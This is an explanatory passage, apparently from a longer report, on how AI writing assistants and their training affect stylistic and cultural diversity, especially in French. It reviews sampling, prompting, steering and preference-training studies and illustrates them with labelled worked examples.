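This example uses invented numbers for two authors. Anne prefers *aussi* 90% of the time and Bruno 50%, while the assistant starts at 20%. Both authors have a conformity of 0.5. The table shows the percentage of *aussi* once it stops changing, with ρ set to two-thirds for the personal models.

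| Arrangement | Assistant | Anne | Bruno | Gap in points | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 90 | 50 | 40 | 0.102 |
| Shared, never changes | 20 | 55 | 35 | 20 | 0.020 |
| Shared, retrained | 70 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 0.024 |
| Personal, retrained | 80 and 60 | 85 | 55 | 30 | 0.055 |

With a fixed assistant, each author ends at (1 − λ)*r*ᵢ + λ*q*, which for Anne is half of 90 plus half of 20. Retraining moves the assistant to 70, the average of the two authors' preferences, and pulls both of them back towards *aussi*. It doesn't bring them any closer together, though. Thejaswi and colleagues prove that when everyone conforms equally, retraining changes the norm that authors gather around but leaves the differences between them the same. (The divergence differs slightly, 0.020 against 0.024, because this measure also depends on where the styles lie.)

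Personal models multiply the original gap by (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ), which is 0.75 here. A personal model that learns only from its own user (ρ = 1) keeps the whole gap, while one that learns only from the population (ρ = 0) is the same as the shared model.

Variety therefore survives in this model if people keep different preferences and give them some weight. It disappears if everyone adapts to the same target, and how long that takes depends on how quickly the slowest author adapts. Surprisingly, the loop is not the main danger. Retraining on what people write can even help a language by making the assistant sound more like its users.

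That conclusion depends on authors having preferences of their own. The people who filled the Greenlandic Wikipedia couldn't read what they were publishing, so their conformity was 1. If every author is like that, the formula for the retrained norm becomes zero divided by zero, because there are no human preferences left to determine it. The framework also assumes that the retrained model copies the average of its users exactly, which leaves out the underuse of rare forms that worries Vanmassenhove. If each retraining also made rare forms rarer, retraining would no longer be harmless.

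The other strong assumption is that preferences are fixed. An adult who learned to write before 2022 may keep the same preferred style for life, but assistants will help form the preferred style of a child who learns French partly from them.

Thejaswi and colleagues simulated 100 authors with random styles over ten abstract features for 200 rounds, and repeated this 100 times. The average divergence started at about 0.175. With personal models it ended at 0.057 when ρ was 0, 0.095 when it was two-thirds and 0.171 when it was 1. These simulated authors differed in how much they conformed, and in this setting retraining a shared model reduced variety slightly more than leaving it fixed. This is probably because a fixed model can be far from its users' styles, so the authors who copy it stand apart from those who don't, while a retrained model stays near the middle of the group's styles. The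 extra variety under the fixed model would then come partly from some authors adopting a style foreign to all of them.

The simulations use made-up parameters, and Thejaswi and colleagues say they aren't forecasts. Estimating λ for real French writers would take an experiment that follows the same people for months. A shorter experiment could overstate the lasting loss of diversity. In the simulations, diversity dropped below its final level in the first few rounds, then partly recovered as the simulated writers gradually drifted back towards their own preferences.

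### When conforming pays

People don't adopt an assistant's style at random. Clear, polished text can please a reviewer or an employer. Thejaswi and colleagues therefore also let authors choose their conformity, using a fixed shared model. In the simplest version, every author gains *b* from writing close to the assistant's norm, loses *c* from abandoning their own style, and values being distinguishable from other authors by θ. When *b* is more than twice θ, the conformity that authors choose and the conformity that would be best for all of them together are

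$$\lambda_{\text{chosen}}=\frac{b-\theta}{b-\theta+c},\qquad \lambda_{\text{best}}=\frac{b-2\theta}{b-2\theta+c}$$

With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and θ = 1, authors each choose to give up two-thirds of their distinctive style when giving up half would be better. Diversity depends on the square of the fraction they keep, so the best outcome has 2.25 times as much diversity as the actual one. Thejaswi and colleagues call this ratio the price of monoculture.

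Authors conform too much because each considers only their own loss. When Anne starts to write like the assistant, Bruno also loses someone to stand out from, as does anyone who refuses to use an assistant. If nobody cares about being distinctive, θ is 0, the two formulas agree, and conformity is just useful standardisation.

The result holds when authors differ from the assistant in unrelated ways, but it can reverse when they differ in the same way, like two Quebec writers who both prefer *casse-tête* to *puzzle*. If one of them gives up the word, the other becomes more distinctive and, in this model, better off. That seems wrong for a regional variety. People in Quebec presumably value *casse-tête* because they share it, and a formula that rewards only being different from other people can't represent that.

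### Resistance, and tools for small languages

Some researchers expect people to resist cultural flattening. *AI与人* ("AI and people"; Liu Xia, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, summarises a *Nature* report. It cites Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, who points out that some broad measures of diversity, such as the number of languages, fell during globalisation while new small-scale cultures kept appearing. The article adds that culture is resilient because people want to be distinctive, especially when they fear that readers will take their writing for a machine's. It also reports that more and more people avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI.

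In the mathematical model, these people have a high θ or a low λ. The later fall of *delve* in podcasts may be evidence of such people. But people can avoid a few notorious words and keep the rest of the register, as the continued decline of the plain *araboda* in Korean abstracts suggests. Acerbi's example is also little comfort for a small language like Greenlandic. New slang among French teenagers adds variety to the world, but the measure that fell is the number of languages, which slang doesn't raise.

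Models can also help people write in small languages. Robin Anawak, a researcher in Iqaluit in the Canadian Arctic, is building an Inuktitut translation and learning tool, and told Baker that AI has enormous potential to help people learn the language. Younger Inuit were less likely to speak Inuktitut very well in 2022 than in 2017. Mehdi's company has developed an Inuktitut translator with community members to make sure it was accurate. The article gives no test results for either tool.

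Wikipedia's experience suggests that having someone who can check the text and wants to write it matters more than the tools. Inari Sámi, a language of northern Finland with only a few hundred speakers, got its own edition in 2020. In Wikimedia Norge's *From the incubator to the world* (2020), contributor Fabrizio Brecciaroli describes adding content every day since February of that year. The Language Committee was then approving four to six new editions a year. Greenlandic speakers can still try the same route from the Incubator, but they would first have to work out which of the old articles make sense.

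## Choices made when the model writes: sampling, prompts and language of reasoning

The Wikipedia editions of small languages lack people who can write and check the text. French has many such people, and current assistants already write it fluently, so the question for French speakers is how much variety they can get from an existing model without retraining it. They can change how the model picks words, which language it reasons in, or what they ask it for.

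These methods have two goals. Variety among answers means that ten requests for a story opening produce ten different openings. Cultural fit means that a reader in Dakar who asks about a tenancy gets an answer based on Senegalese law. A method that improves one may leave the other unchanged or make it worse.

### What temperature can and can't do

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has written *La pluie* ("the rain") and is choosing a verb. It gives *tombe* ("falls") a probability of 90%, *tambourine* ("drums") 7% and *crépite* ("patters") 3%. At a temperature of 2, the decoding procedure takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results, which gives 68.4%, 19.1% and 12.5%. *Crépite* becomes about four times as likely, but *tombe* is still the most likely verb because temperature never changes the order of the options. That may be why Milička and colleagues saw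 no systematic effect of temperature on style, and why Juzek's ranking of favoured words barely changed with it.

Raising the temperature is also a poor way to reach phrasings that the model gives almost no weight, because it makes every other unlikely token more likely too. Suppose that after *La pluie*, a poet's verb has one chance in a million, and so does each of 10,000 tokens that make no sense there. At a temperature of 1, the nonsense tokens add up to only 1%. At 2, each token's weight is the square root of its probability, so the nonsense tokens weigh 0.001 each and 10 together, against about 1.4 for the three verbs. Nearly nine picks in ten would be nonsense.

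Systems therefore combine a high temperature with a cut-off. A fairly new cut-off, min-p, drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. Jiang and colleagues tested it with a fraction of one-tenth and a temperature of 2. If the cut comes after the temperature adjustment, these settings keep a word only if the model originally gave it at least a hundredth of the probability of *tombe*. That keeps the three verbs and removes the nonsense, but it also removes the poet's verb.

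With these settings, 81% of answer pairs from the same model still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61.2% were above 0.8. With ordinary sampling, the shares were about 92% and 79%. The ordinary-sampling figures are based on averages for each model and request, and the min-p figures probably are too. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even answers with different ideas typically score about 0.7, so the 81% is weaker evidence of repetition than the 61.2%. At most a third of pairs with different ideas passed 0.8. Min-p made the answers somewhat more varied, but most of the repetition remained.

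All of these requests were in English, and Davey and colleagues kept the decoding settings fixed across their thirteen languages, so the effect of decoding on French answers is unknown. Jiang and colleagues also point out that min-p suits creative tasks better than questions with one right answer. They add that relying on such settings leaves users to choose and configure them, but most people who write with a chat app never see a temperature setting.

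### Reasoning in Hebrew, answering in English

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts how many of a model's answers are really different, which average similarity doesn't show. The researchers wrote 100 of the test's questions and took another 1,000 from real ChatGPT conversations. Two answers count as different only if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and different names count as one. The researchers labelled 1,000 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on them. On new pairs, it agreed with their judgement 79% of the time.

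When researchers asked GPT-4o for the best car to buy in 2023, it recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of the answers they print. Eight of the researchers named eight different cars. Across the whole test, GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76. Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters scored highest, at 6.74, but it did worse than GPT-4o on a measure that also takes quality into account. All these models are now old.

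Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, used the 100 handwritten questions to test an unusual way of getting more variety. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Xu and Zhang put English questions to three sizes of Qwen3 and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and changed the language of the reasoning in two steps:

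- Right after the marker that opens the reasoning, they inserted a few words in the chosen language. For French these were *D'accord, l'utilisateur demande* ("Okay, the user is asking"). The model then continued in that language almost every time.
- After the reasoning ended, they inserted an English sentence announcing that the answer would be in English only.

The scores are based on 15 answers to each question for each of 15 languages, sampled at a temperature of 0.6. Each score is the number of distinct answers as a percentage of the 15. In the last column, each of the 15 answers came from reasoning in a different language.

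| Model | English | French | Average of the 14 other languages | One answer per language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 28.6 | 33.9 | 36.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 26.2 | 29.5 | 31.5 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 35.0 | 40.8 | 40.3 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek 14B | 38.3 | 42.3 | 46.0 | 52.1 |

Switching from English to another language raised the score by 5.3 to 7.7 points on average, or about one more distinct answer in 15. Mixing the languages added about two. The average similarity between answers fell by only 1.0 to 2.6 points out of 100, so the answers were still much alike.

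The gains varied widely between languages. Reasoning in Hebrew raised the smallest Qwen model's score by 12.8 points, while reasoning in Chinese raised it by only 0.5. French raised the scores of all four models by 3.3 to 5.8 points, but for three of them the gain was smaller than the average across languages. On the 100 requests that Jiang and colleagues had used, the gains from French were much smaller, at 0.6, −0.7, 0 and 2.7 points, but mixing languages still raised scores by 4.5 to 10.1 points.

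Xu and Zhang attribute the differences to how far each language moves the model's internal states from those it has when reasoning in English. More distant languages gave more distinct answers (correlations of 0.72 to 0.88 on the first set), and French, Spanish, German and Chinese were among the closest. But the model may also know the more distant languages less well. If weaker models vary more partly because they make more mistakes, mistakes could also explain some of the variety when a model reasons in Tagalog or Hebrew.

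GPT-4o mini rated the quality of every answer out of 100, and answers reasoned in other languages averaged 1.0 to 2.2 points lower than those reasoned in English. Xu and Zhang consider this negligible, but the loss was larger for some of the languages that added the most variety. With DeepSeek, reasoning in Hebrew raised variety by 11.3 points and lowered quality by 6.7 points. The rating covers only whether an answer follows the instruction and is clear, fluent and grammatical, so it would not detect a weak idea written in good English. On the second set of questions, the published quality scores for the three Qwen models are identical to those on the first set in every language, presumably because of a copying error, so only DeepSeek's scores can serve as evidence there.

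Reasoning in other languages also seems to have some of the same effect as raising the temperature. With the smallest Qwen model, mixing reasoning languages at a temperature of 1 gave about as much variety as reasoning in English at 2. The advantage of mixing grew with the number of answers. When Xu and Zhang drew up to 200 answers from about 100 languages, the number of distinct answers levelled off much more slowly than with any single language.

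This experiment measures variety among English answers, so it doesn't show whether reasoning in Occitan would give a French novelist more varied French. Reasoning in French, the natural choice for French speakers, had one of the weaker effects. Takase and Honda also found that it can lower a model's scores on French mathematics problems. The method requires inserting text into the model's reasoning, which is easy with a downloaded model but rarely possible in a commercial app.

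### Asking for several answers at once

Users can prompt a model for more varied answers. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues tried four approaches on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro, collecting eight answers to each handwritten question. Rewording the question each time helped only slightly, as did telling the model that it was "a producer of unique answers". When they asked for another answer in the same conversation, with the earlier ones still visible, all three models roughly matched the variety of the eight researchers' own answers. The researchers consider their answers a low estimate of human variety because they all work at the same institution.

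So the models can produce the other answers, but they need their earlier ones in context to avoid repeating them. That helps a single writer who keeps asking, but does little for a thousand writers who each ask once in separate conversations, because they will mostly get the same first answer.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, go further and ask for the probabilities too. Their prompt requests five responses at once, each with a stated probability, drawn at random either from the full range or only from responses with a probability below 0.10. They reason that alignment training makes a model give the most typical answer to any request. A request for one joke therefore gets the best-known joke, while a request for five jokes with probabilities gets a spread of jokes, which should resemble the range the model learned in pretraining.

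The probabilities the model states are text it writes, not the probabilities it uses to pick words, but they aren't arbitrary. When the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 name American states and give a probability for each, the averages over ten trials were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. Models asked directly for a state kept giving California and Texas.

They tested the method on 100 poems to continue, 100 stories and 100 joke topics, with 30 answers to each. Measured by embeddings, the answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as when they asked for one at a time. Direct requests for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" kept producing stories about a woman called Elara who has vanished from her partner Liam's bed. With the new prompt, one story was about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia and another was about the last star going out.

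People also noticed the difference. For each kind of text, 30 participants rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One at a time | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced almost all of the gain for jokes, but on its own it made little difference for poems and stories, where the probabilities mattered more.

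The method also recovered much of the variety that alignment training had removed. In Tülu 3, an open model with published versions from each training stage, the base model's poems had a diversity of 45.4%. After preference training, diversity was 10.8% (23.8% of the base model's level) when the researchers asked for one poem at a time, and about 30% (66.8% of that level) with the new prompt. Raising the temperature as well further improved the balance between variety and quality. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. The basic version of the prompt lowered quality somewhat, especially in the smaller models.

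In a later study, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the original verbalized sampling prompt, which asks the model for probabilities, scored lower than a plain request to list all possible answers on the handwritten *NoveltyBench* questions. The score for each set of 50 answers was the total quality of the distinct ones, as a share of the best possible total. GPT-4o scored 11.0% with the plain request and 7.3% with verbalized sampling, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.0% and 9.1%. These results may be compatible with the earlier study, since many of the questions invite short answers, for which a plain list already works well.

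Asking for lists lowers the quality of the answers, though. Liu and colleagues gave real ChatGPT requests to 18 open models, choosing one at random for each request. Out of 50 answers, 13.7 were distinct on average when the model gave one at a time and 27.8 when it listed as many as it could, but average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7. On the handwritten questions, the listed answers were about a third as long, and those late in a list were worse than those near the top. Switching models helped less than the results of Davey and colleagues would suggest. Splitting the 50 answers between the two best models raised the score only from 23.8% to 25.6%, and adding more models didn't raise it further.

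All of these prompting tests used English, and they measured how varied the outputs were, not how well they suited a particular culture. If verbalized sampling does restore the range of the pretraining text, it also reproduces that text's gaps. A French speaker who asks for five cities to set a novel in might get Lyon and Marseille as well as Paris, but Dakar and Liège only as often as French web pages mention them.

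### Many cultures or the right one

*Multilingual prompting* is meant to bring a range of cultures into a model's answers. *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (2025) describes asking a model one question in several versions. Each version includes a cultural cue, such as a persona born in Beijing, and is written in the matching language. The researchers then translate the answers into English and pool them.

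Xu and Zhang compared a version of this, which only translated the question, with mixed-language reasoning and simpler methods. One of their tests used 282 multiple-choice questions about values from the World Values Survey. They drew 15 answers to each and scored how evenly these were spread over the options:

$$H=\frac{-\sum_{o}p(o)\log p(o)}{\log |O|}$$

Here *p*(*o*) is the share of answers that are option *o*, and |*O*| is the number of options. The score is 0 if all the answers are the same and 1 if every option is equally common, and Xu and Zhang multiply it by 100. With four options, if twelve answers are one option and three are another, the multiplied score is 36.

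| Method | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | DeepSeek 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in English | 40.0 | 31.6 | 40.1 | 52.3 |
| Higher temperature (1.0) | 39.0 | 32.7 | 43.6 | 60.1 |
| Asking for a novel answer | 52.7 | 38.0 | 53.4 | 54.7 |
| Translating the question | 52.0 | 45.1 | 46.1 | 67.2 |
| Mixed-language reasoning | 59.0 | 48.4 | 50.4 | 73.3 |

Mixed-language reasoning scored highest with three of the four models. With the fourth, Qwen3 32B, a plain request for a novel answer scored higher, although Xu and Zhang say that mixed-language reasoning always did best. A model that answered at random would score close to 100, so a high score shows that the answers differ but not that they match the views of people in any country. French was one of the fifteen languages, but the scores don't show which answers came from the French versions.

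Judging cultural fit requires a comparison with a particular place. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that naming a nationality in the prompt brought models' survey answers closer to those of real people in that country than changing the language did. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, July 2026) compares this kind of prompt with a more technical method, with the aim of making Google's Gemma 3 12B, prompted in English, answer as it does when prompted in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. The test used facts with more than one defensible answer, such as the nationality of someone with dual citizenship, because models often favour different answers in different languages.

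The simple method was a persona prompt, which told the model to take the perspective of someone from the target population. The more technical method, steering, changes the model's internal states while it writes. Manev paired the answer the model preferred in English with the one it preferred in another language, such as German, and used many such pairs to compute a direction in the internal states from the English preferences towards the German ones. Adding that direction at one layer, multiplied by a chosen strength, pushes the model towards the answers it prefers in German. Finding good settings required searching all 48 layers and 15 strengths.

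Both methods worked on the disputed facts. Manev measured the distance between the answers to English and German prompts on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. On the version of the test with the clearest results, a persona cut the distance for German from 0.524 to 0.396, and steering cut it to 0.436. For Bulgarian, the distance fell from 0.583 to 0.490 with a persona and 0.504 with steering. The reductions for Spanish were smaller and could be due to chance.

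Steering also damaged answers about ordinary facts that needed no correction. In one of Manev's configurations, steering with the Bulgarian direction moved the answers for 182 subjects further from the target and those for 36 closer to it. The persona prompt barely changed these answers.

The biggest difference appeared in a second test, which presented 50 everyday situations per language as multiple-choice questions in English. The model chose the option typical of the target culture 86.0% of the time with a persona, 33.3% with steering and 32.7% with neither. Manev concludes, much as Veselovsky and colleagues did, that the model already had much of the relevant cultural knowledge but did not use it by default.

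But picking the German option from a list is easier than writing something a German reader would find natural, and this kind of test may reward stereotypes. Manev didn't ask Germans what they would choose. When *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compared models with real survey answers, naming the country didn't always help.

A persona can also reduce variety. If a model picks the typical German option 86% of the time, its answers as a German are probably more uniform than its default answers, and perhaps more uniform than those of actual Germans. A single French persona would make this worse, because "answer as a French speaker" would most likely produce answers suited to France. Separate personas for Quebec, Belgium and Senegal would at least make answers differ between countries. However, Manev didn't test French, and matched personas to languages rather than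 countries.

### Samples of a writer's own style

A writer can also paste in a few of their own texts and ask for more in the same style. The goal is for people who use the same assistant to still write differently from one another. There seem to be no direct tests of this with ordinary users' texts in French or English, but two experiments described earlier come close.

ChatGPT had the real speech when it imitated the French presidents, and the assistants that continued English and Czech texts had the first 500 words. The models still missed parts of the original style. Neither experiment included a run without the sample, so the samples may have helped a good deal.

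Pasting a few pages of a writer's own work into the prompt is a simpler alternative to the personal models that Thejaswi and colleagues analyse. It could preserve differences between writers in a similar way only if the assistant also followed less conspicuous features, such as sentence length and function words. Sentence length was too regular in ChatGPT's speeches, and the imitations of Proust and Céline were weakest in their function words.

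## Choices made in training: preference data, diversity rewards and models built for French

Most people who write with an assistant type a request and use the first answer, without pasting in samples of their own style or asking for several versions, so the variety of their texts depends largely on what developers did in training. Jiang and colleagues concluded from their English study that the remedy has to come at that stage. Schaeffer and colleagues call that conclusion unsupported, because changing the prompt reliably raised the measured diversity of the answers. But a change in training reaches everyone who uses the model, including people who never adjust their prompts.

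### One reward for many judges

In a common form of alignment training, developers use people's choices between answers to train a second model, the reward model. It gives each answer a single score, regardless of who is asking, with higher scores for the kind of answer people preferred. Developers then train the assistant to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

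Suppose, with invented numbers, that the request is for a letter of condolence in French. Half the judges like a solemn, literary letter and dislike a plain one that sounds like a neighbour talking. The other half have the opposite taste. Both groups find a polite, neutral letter acceptable. If *r*(*y*) is the average mark for letter *y*, and the starting model writes that letter with probability π₀(*y*), the best possible result of the training is

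$$\pi(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where β is the strength of the penalty for changing. With β at 0.25, the training has this effect:

| Letter | Group 1's mark | Group 2's mark | Average mark | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary | 10 | 0 | 5 | 45% | 7% |
| Plain | 0 | 10 | 5 | 45% | 7% |
| Neutral | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10% | 86% |

The neutral letter is nobody's favourite, but the trained model writes it six times out of seven.

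Developers often ask judges to choose between two answers instead of scoring each one, and training then tends to favour the majority's choice. Suppose 60% of the judges prefer the literary letter to the plain one, and the model starts by writing each half the time. A standard reward model converts the vote into a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) between the two scores. The formula then gives odds of 1.5 to the power 1/β in favour of the literary letter. With β at 1, the model writes it 60% of the time, as often as people prefer it, but with β at 0.25 it does so 84% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as for lowering the temperature, except that the change is built into the model. Training usually stops well short of this theoretical optimum, but it pushes in that direction.

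Averaging can also happen before training starts. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among annotators, notes that the preference dataset HelpSteer2 at first included only the mean scores of its five annotators, though a later version includes each person's score. The paper also cites research showing that, when labels are merged, a model gets as much reward for a decisive answer where people disagree as where they agree.

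### Before and after

Experiments on this are recent, and nearly all used English. Studies of Tülu 3 (2025) and Olmo 3 (2026) both found that the finished assistants gave much less varied answers than their base models.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, isolated the effect of a quality reward. They further trained the 8-billion-parameter assistant version of Llama 3.1 on 10,000 real chat requests, using only a reward model's scores. On the *NoveltyBench* questions, the number of distinct answers it gave out of ten fell from 5.28 to 2.08, although its answers improved on the usual tests. The 70-billion-parameter assistant started with less variety and fell from 2.95 to 2.31.

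This seems to conflict with the Olmo result, where versions that learned only from rewards kept 93% of the base model's spread. The difference may come from what the reward measured. A reward for a correct solution is the same however the solution is worded, but a reward model that scores general chat answers can favour one tone and one layout. If so, reinforcement learning doesn't in itself reduce variety, and the choice of reward matters more.

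Alignment may also narrow cultural content. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) describes work by Adilazuarda and colleagues on a "cultural data funnel", in which explicit cultural signals become much rarer in the later stages of training. A developer could therefore pretrain a model on a great deal of French writing and still finish training it on material with little French culture in it.

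Evidence from French is thin. Davey and colleagues argue that English-heavy pretraining or alignment can't be the only cause, since models gave uniform answers in all thirteen languages. But they didn't compare any model with its own earlier stages, so their data can't show how much of the French gap alignment created. The comparison of base models and assistants in Czech failed because the base models couldn't write usable Czech.

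### What people in five countries chose

If averaging over similar judges is part of the problem, one remedy is to ask a broader range of people and keep their answers separate. Researchers at Meta did this for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which combines a survey, training experiments and a public dataset called Community Alignment.

The survey covered 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast, with four answers to each. Two answers took opposite sides on a question of values, one was balanced, and one was the default answer of Llama 3.3, a Meta model. Most of the contrasts came from two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to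 secular and rational ones, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression.

Preferences varied widely within every country but differed little between countries. In each country, most people were near the balanced middle, but many were at each extreme. Being French therefore did not predict a person's preferences on these requests very well.

The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests freely and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the same two scales. Nearly all the English answers fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, which covered only 41% of people's preferences. French answers leaned the same way, but slightly less, and some models moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. Raising the temperature didn't reliably widen the range of values.

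The 41% comes from the main analysis, which leaves out every case where someone chose Llama's default answer. Participants chose the default 51% of the time in France, twice the rate expected by chance, and 61% of the time in the United States. The researchers had a fair reason to exclude these choices, since the default usually expressed secular or self-expressive values, which gave those values two of the four answers on offer. But about half the time, French participants seem to have been content with the kind of answer that models already give. When the researchers included these choices, preferences shifted towards self-expression, though many people still leaned towards survival values and opinion on tradition remained evenly split.

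So the default answer is popular, as expected after training on averaged preferences. But most models offer only this kind of answer, which leaves out the many people who would have chosen something else.

### Offering answers that differ

Asking more people doesn't help if the answers they choose from are all alike. Someone grieving may want an answer that mentions faith, but if a model offers four secular ones, they can only pick the one they mind least. The Meta researchers found that in 60% to 80% of cases, none of the four answers produced by ordinary sampling was traditional or survival-minded.

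Their solution, which they call negatively correlated sampling, makes a kind of answer less likely to appear again once a set includes it. In practice, they prompt one model for four responses at once, representing diverse values. This is similar to the request for a list that worked in Zhang, Yu and colleagues' prompting experiments. On average, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-minded answer rose from 30% to 53%.

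To see whether this made preferences easier to learn, the researchers used the requests from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset that is 99% English. They collected four answers to each request in three ways, then had GPT-4o choose the answer closest to one particular value. They trained Llama models on these choices and compared each trained model with the original. The table shows how often GPT-4o found the trained model's answer closer to the intended value. The results are for the 8-billion-parameter model trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A score of 50% means that training brought the answers no closer to the value.

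| Value to learn | One model, ordinary sampling | Answers from 21 models | One model, four different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Using answers from 21 models was hardly better than using one, because the models gave similar answers. Asking one model for contrasting answers worked much better. The gains were smaller when the researchers put ten example choices in the prompt instead of training the model. Models trained towards survival or traditional values on answers that contained little of either sometimes started refusing, or replying "no" to almost everything, until the researchers raised the penalty for changing the model.

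The test is artificial because its judge always picks the most traditional answer, which no real person would do so consistently, and because GPT-4o both made the choices and graded the results. On 120 hand-labelled comparisons, GPT-4o matched the labels about 86% of the time on tradition and 78% on survival. The experiment supports only the limited conclusion that training can't teach a preference that is absent from the available answers.

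### The French part of Community Alignment

The researchers then used the same sampling method to collect the dataset. It holds 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators judged by their own taste rather than a company's rules. The dataset records which annotator made each choice, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so developers can see where people disagree instead of only an average.

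The 505 annotators in France were all native French speakers, but they were not typical of the country's population. About half had at least started a graduate degree, and only 8% were 55 or older. They also needed some English to read the instructions and explain their choices. The researchers selected a subset of 225 that is closer to the population in age, gender and ethnicity, but not in education.

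The larger limitation for studying French writing is the source of the text. Llama wrote the 1,146 standard requests in English, and professional translators put them into French. Llama also wrote every answer, including those to the annotators' own requests. The prompt asked for answers with different values, not for different kinds of French. If all four answers share the same smooth register, a French annotator can choose between a religious answer and a secular one but can't choose a blunter sentence, a spoken *on* or a regional word. The researchers' argument about missing options therefore applies to style too. The dataset also covers only people in France, so it doesn't show what people in Quebec, Belgium or Senegal prefer.

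The effects of training on Community Alignment are mostly unknown, because the experiments in the table used PRISM's requests. In the one outside test, *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) compared Community Alignment with their own dataset. They trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on the Indian and Brazilian parts of Community Alignment, then compared each model's answers to workplace dilemmas with the country's profile in GLOBE, a survey of managers in 62 societies. The match improved moderately for India and not at all for Brazil. They didn't test France.

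### Closer to each country, but still alike

*PLURAL* uses opinion surveys instead of votes on answers. The Integrated Values Survey combines interviews with 156,658 people in 92 countries. The researchers took 100 respondents from each of 20 of these countries and gave a language model one person's profile and survey answers at a time. The model wrote an everyday dilemma, an answer that person would probably favour and one they would probably reject. This produced about 500,000 examples, all in English, so the dataset covers differences in values but not in language.

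Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate model for each of five countries. Training reduced the error against the GLOBE profiles by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India), while telling the original model where the user came from reduced it by 1.4% to 6.3%. The researchers also asked people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was more typical of their country's values. The probability that they chose the trained model's answer over the original's was 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, where the result could be due to chance. The researchers had selected the 36 dilemmas where the two models differed most, so the improvement would be harder to notice in ordinary use.

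The five models were still much more alike than the five countries, keeping about 18% of the variation between the countries' real profiles. This is a small gain over the original model, which has a single profile for everyone when the prompt doesn't mention a country. Training on the preferred answers alone, without the rejected ones, raised the figure to 30%. The researchers conclude that the data contains the differences between countries, but preference training removes many of them.

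Agarwal and colleagues' dataset preserves whatever respondents believe, including that men have more right to a job than women, and any French version would have the same problem. Training barely changed the models' positions on gender equality, perhaps because earlier safety training limited the change. A developer who wants to represent a country's values has to decide which of them to leave out, and a model that always gives the country's average view can end up stereotyping it.

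### Rewarding variety directly

Li and colleagues took a different approach by changing the reward itself. Their method is called DARLING, for "diversity-aware reinforcement learning". During training, the model writes eight answers to each request. A classifier, trained on the human judgements from *NoveltyBench*, decides for each pair whether the two answers mean essentially the same thing. The diversity of an answer is the share of the other answers that differ from it:

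$$\mathrm{Div}(y_i)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}d(y_i,y_j)$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, and *d* is 1 if two answers differ in meaning and 0 if they don't. DARLING scales this figure to between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the reward model's quality score. The model then becomes more likely to write answers that score above the group's average and less likely to write the others.

Suppose a model writes eight openings for a story set in Marseille (the numbers are again invented). Six describe the old harbour at dawn and score 0.9 each for quality. One is about a baker on strike and scores 0.7. The last is about a football match, is badly written and scores 0.2.

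| Opening | Quality | Above or below average, quality only | Diversity | Quality × diversity | Above or below average, DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour (six times) | 0.9 | +0.11 | 0.29 | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Baker | 0.7 | −0.09 | 1 | 0.70 | +0.39 |
| Football | 0.2 | −0.59 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.11 |

With a quality reward alone, training makes the harbour story even more common and the baker story rarer. With DARLING, the baker story becomes more common, while the football story still becomes rarer because it is bad. DARLING multiplies quality by diversity, so an answer can't make up for poor quality by being different.

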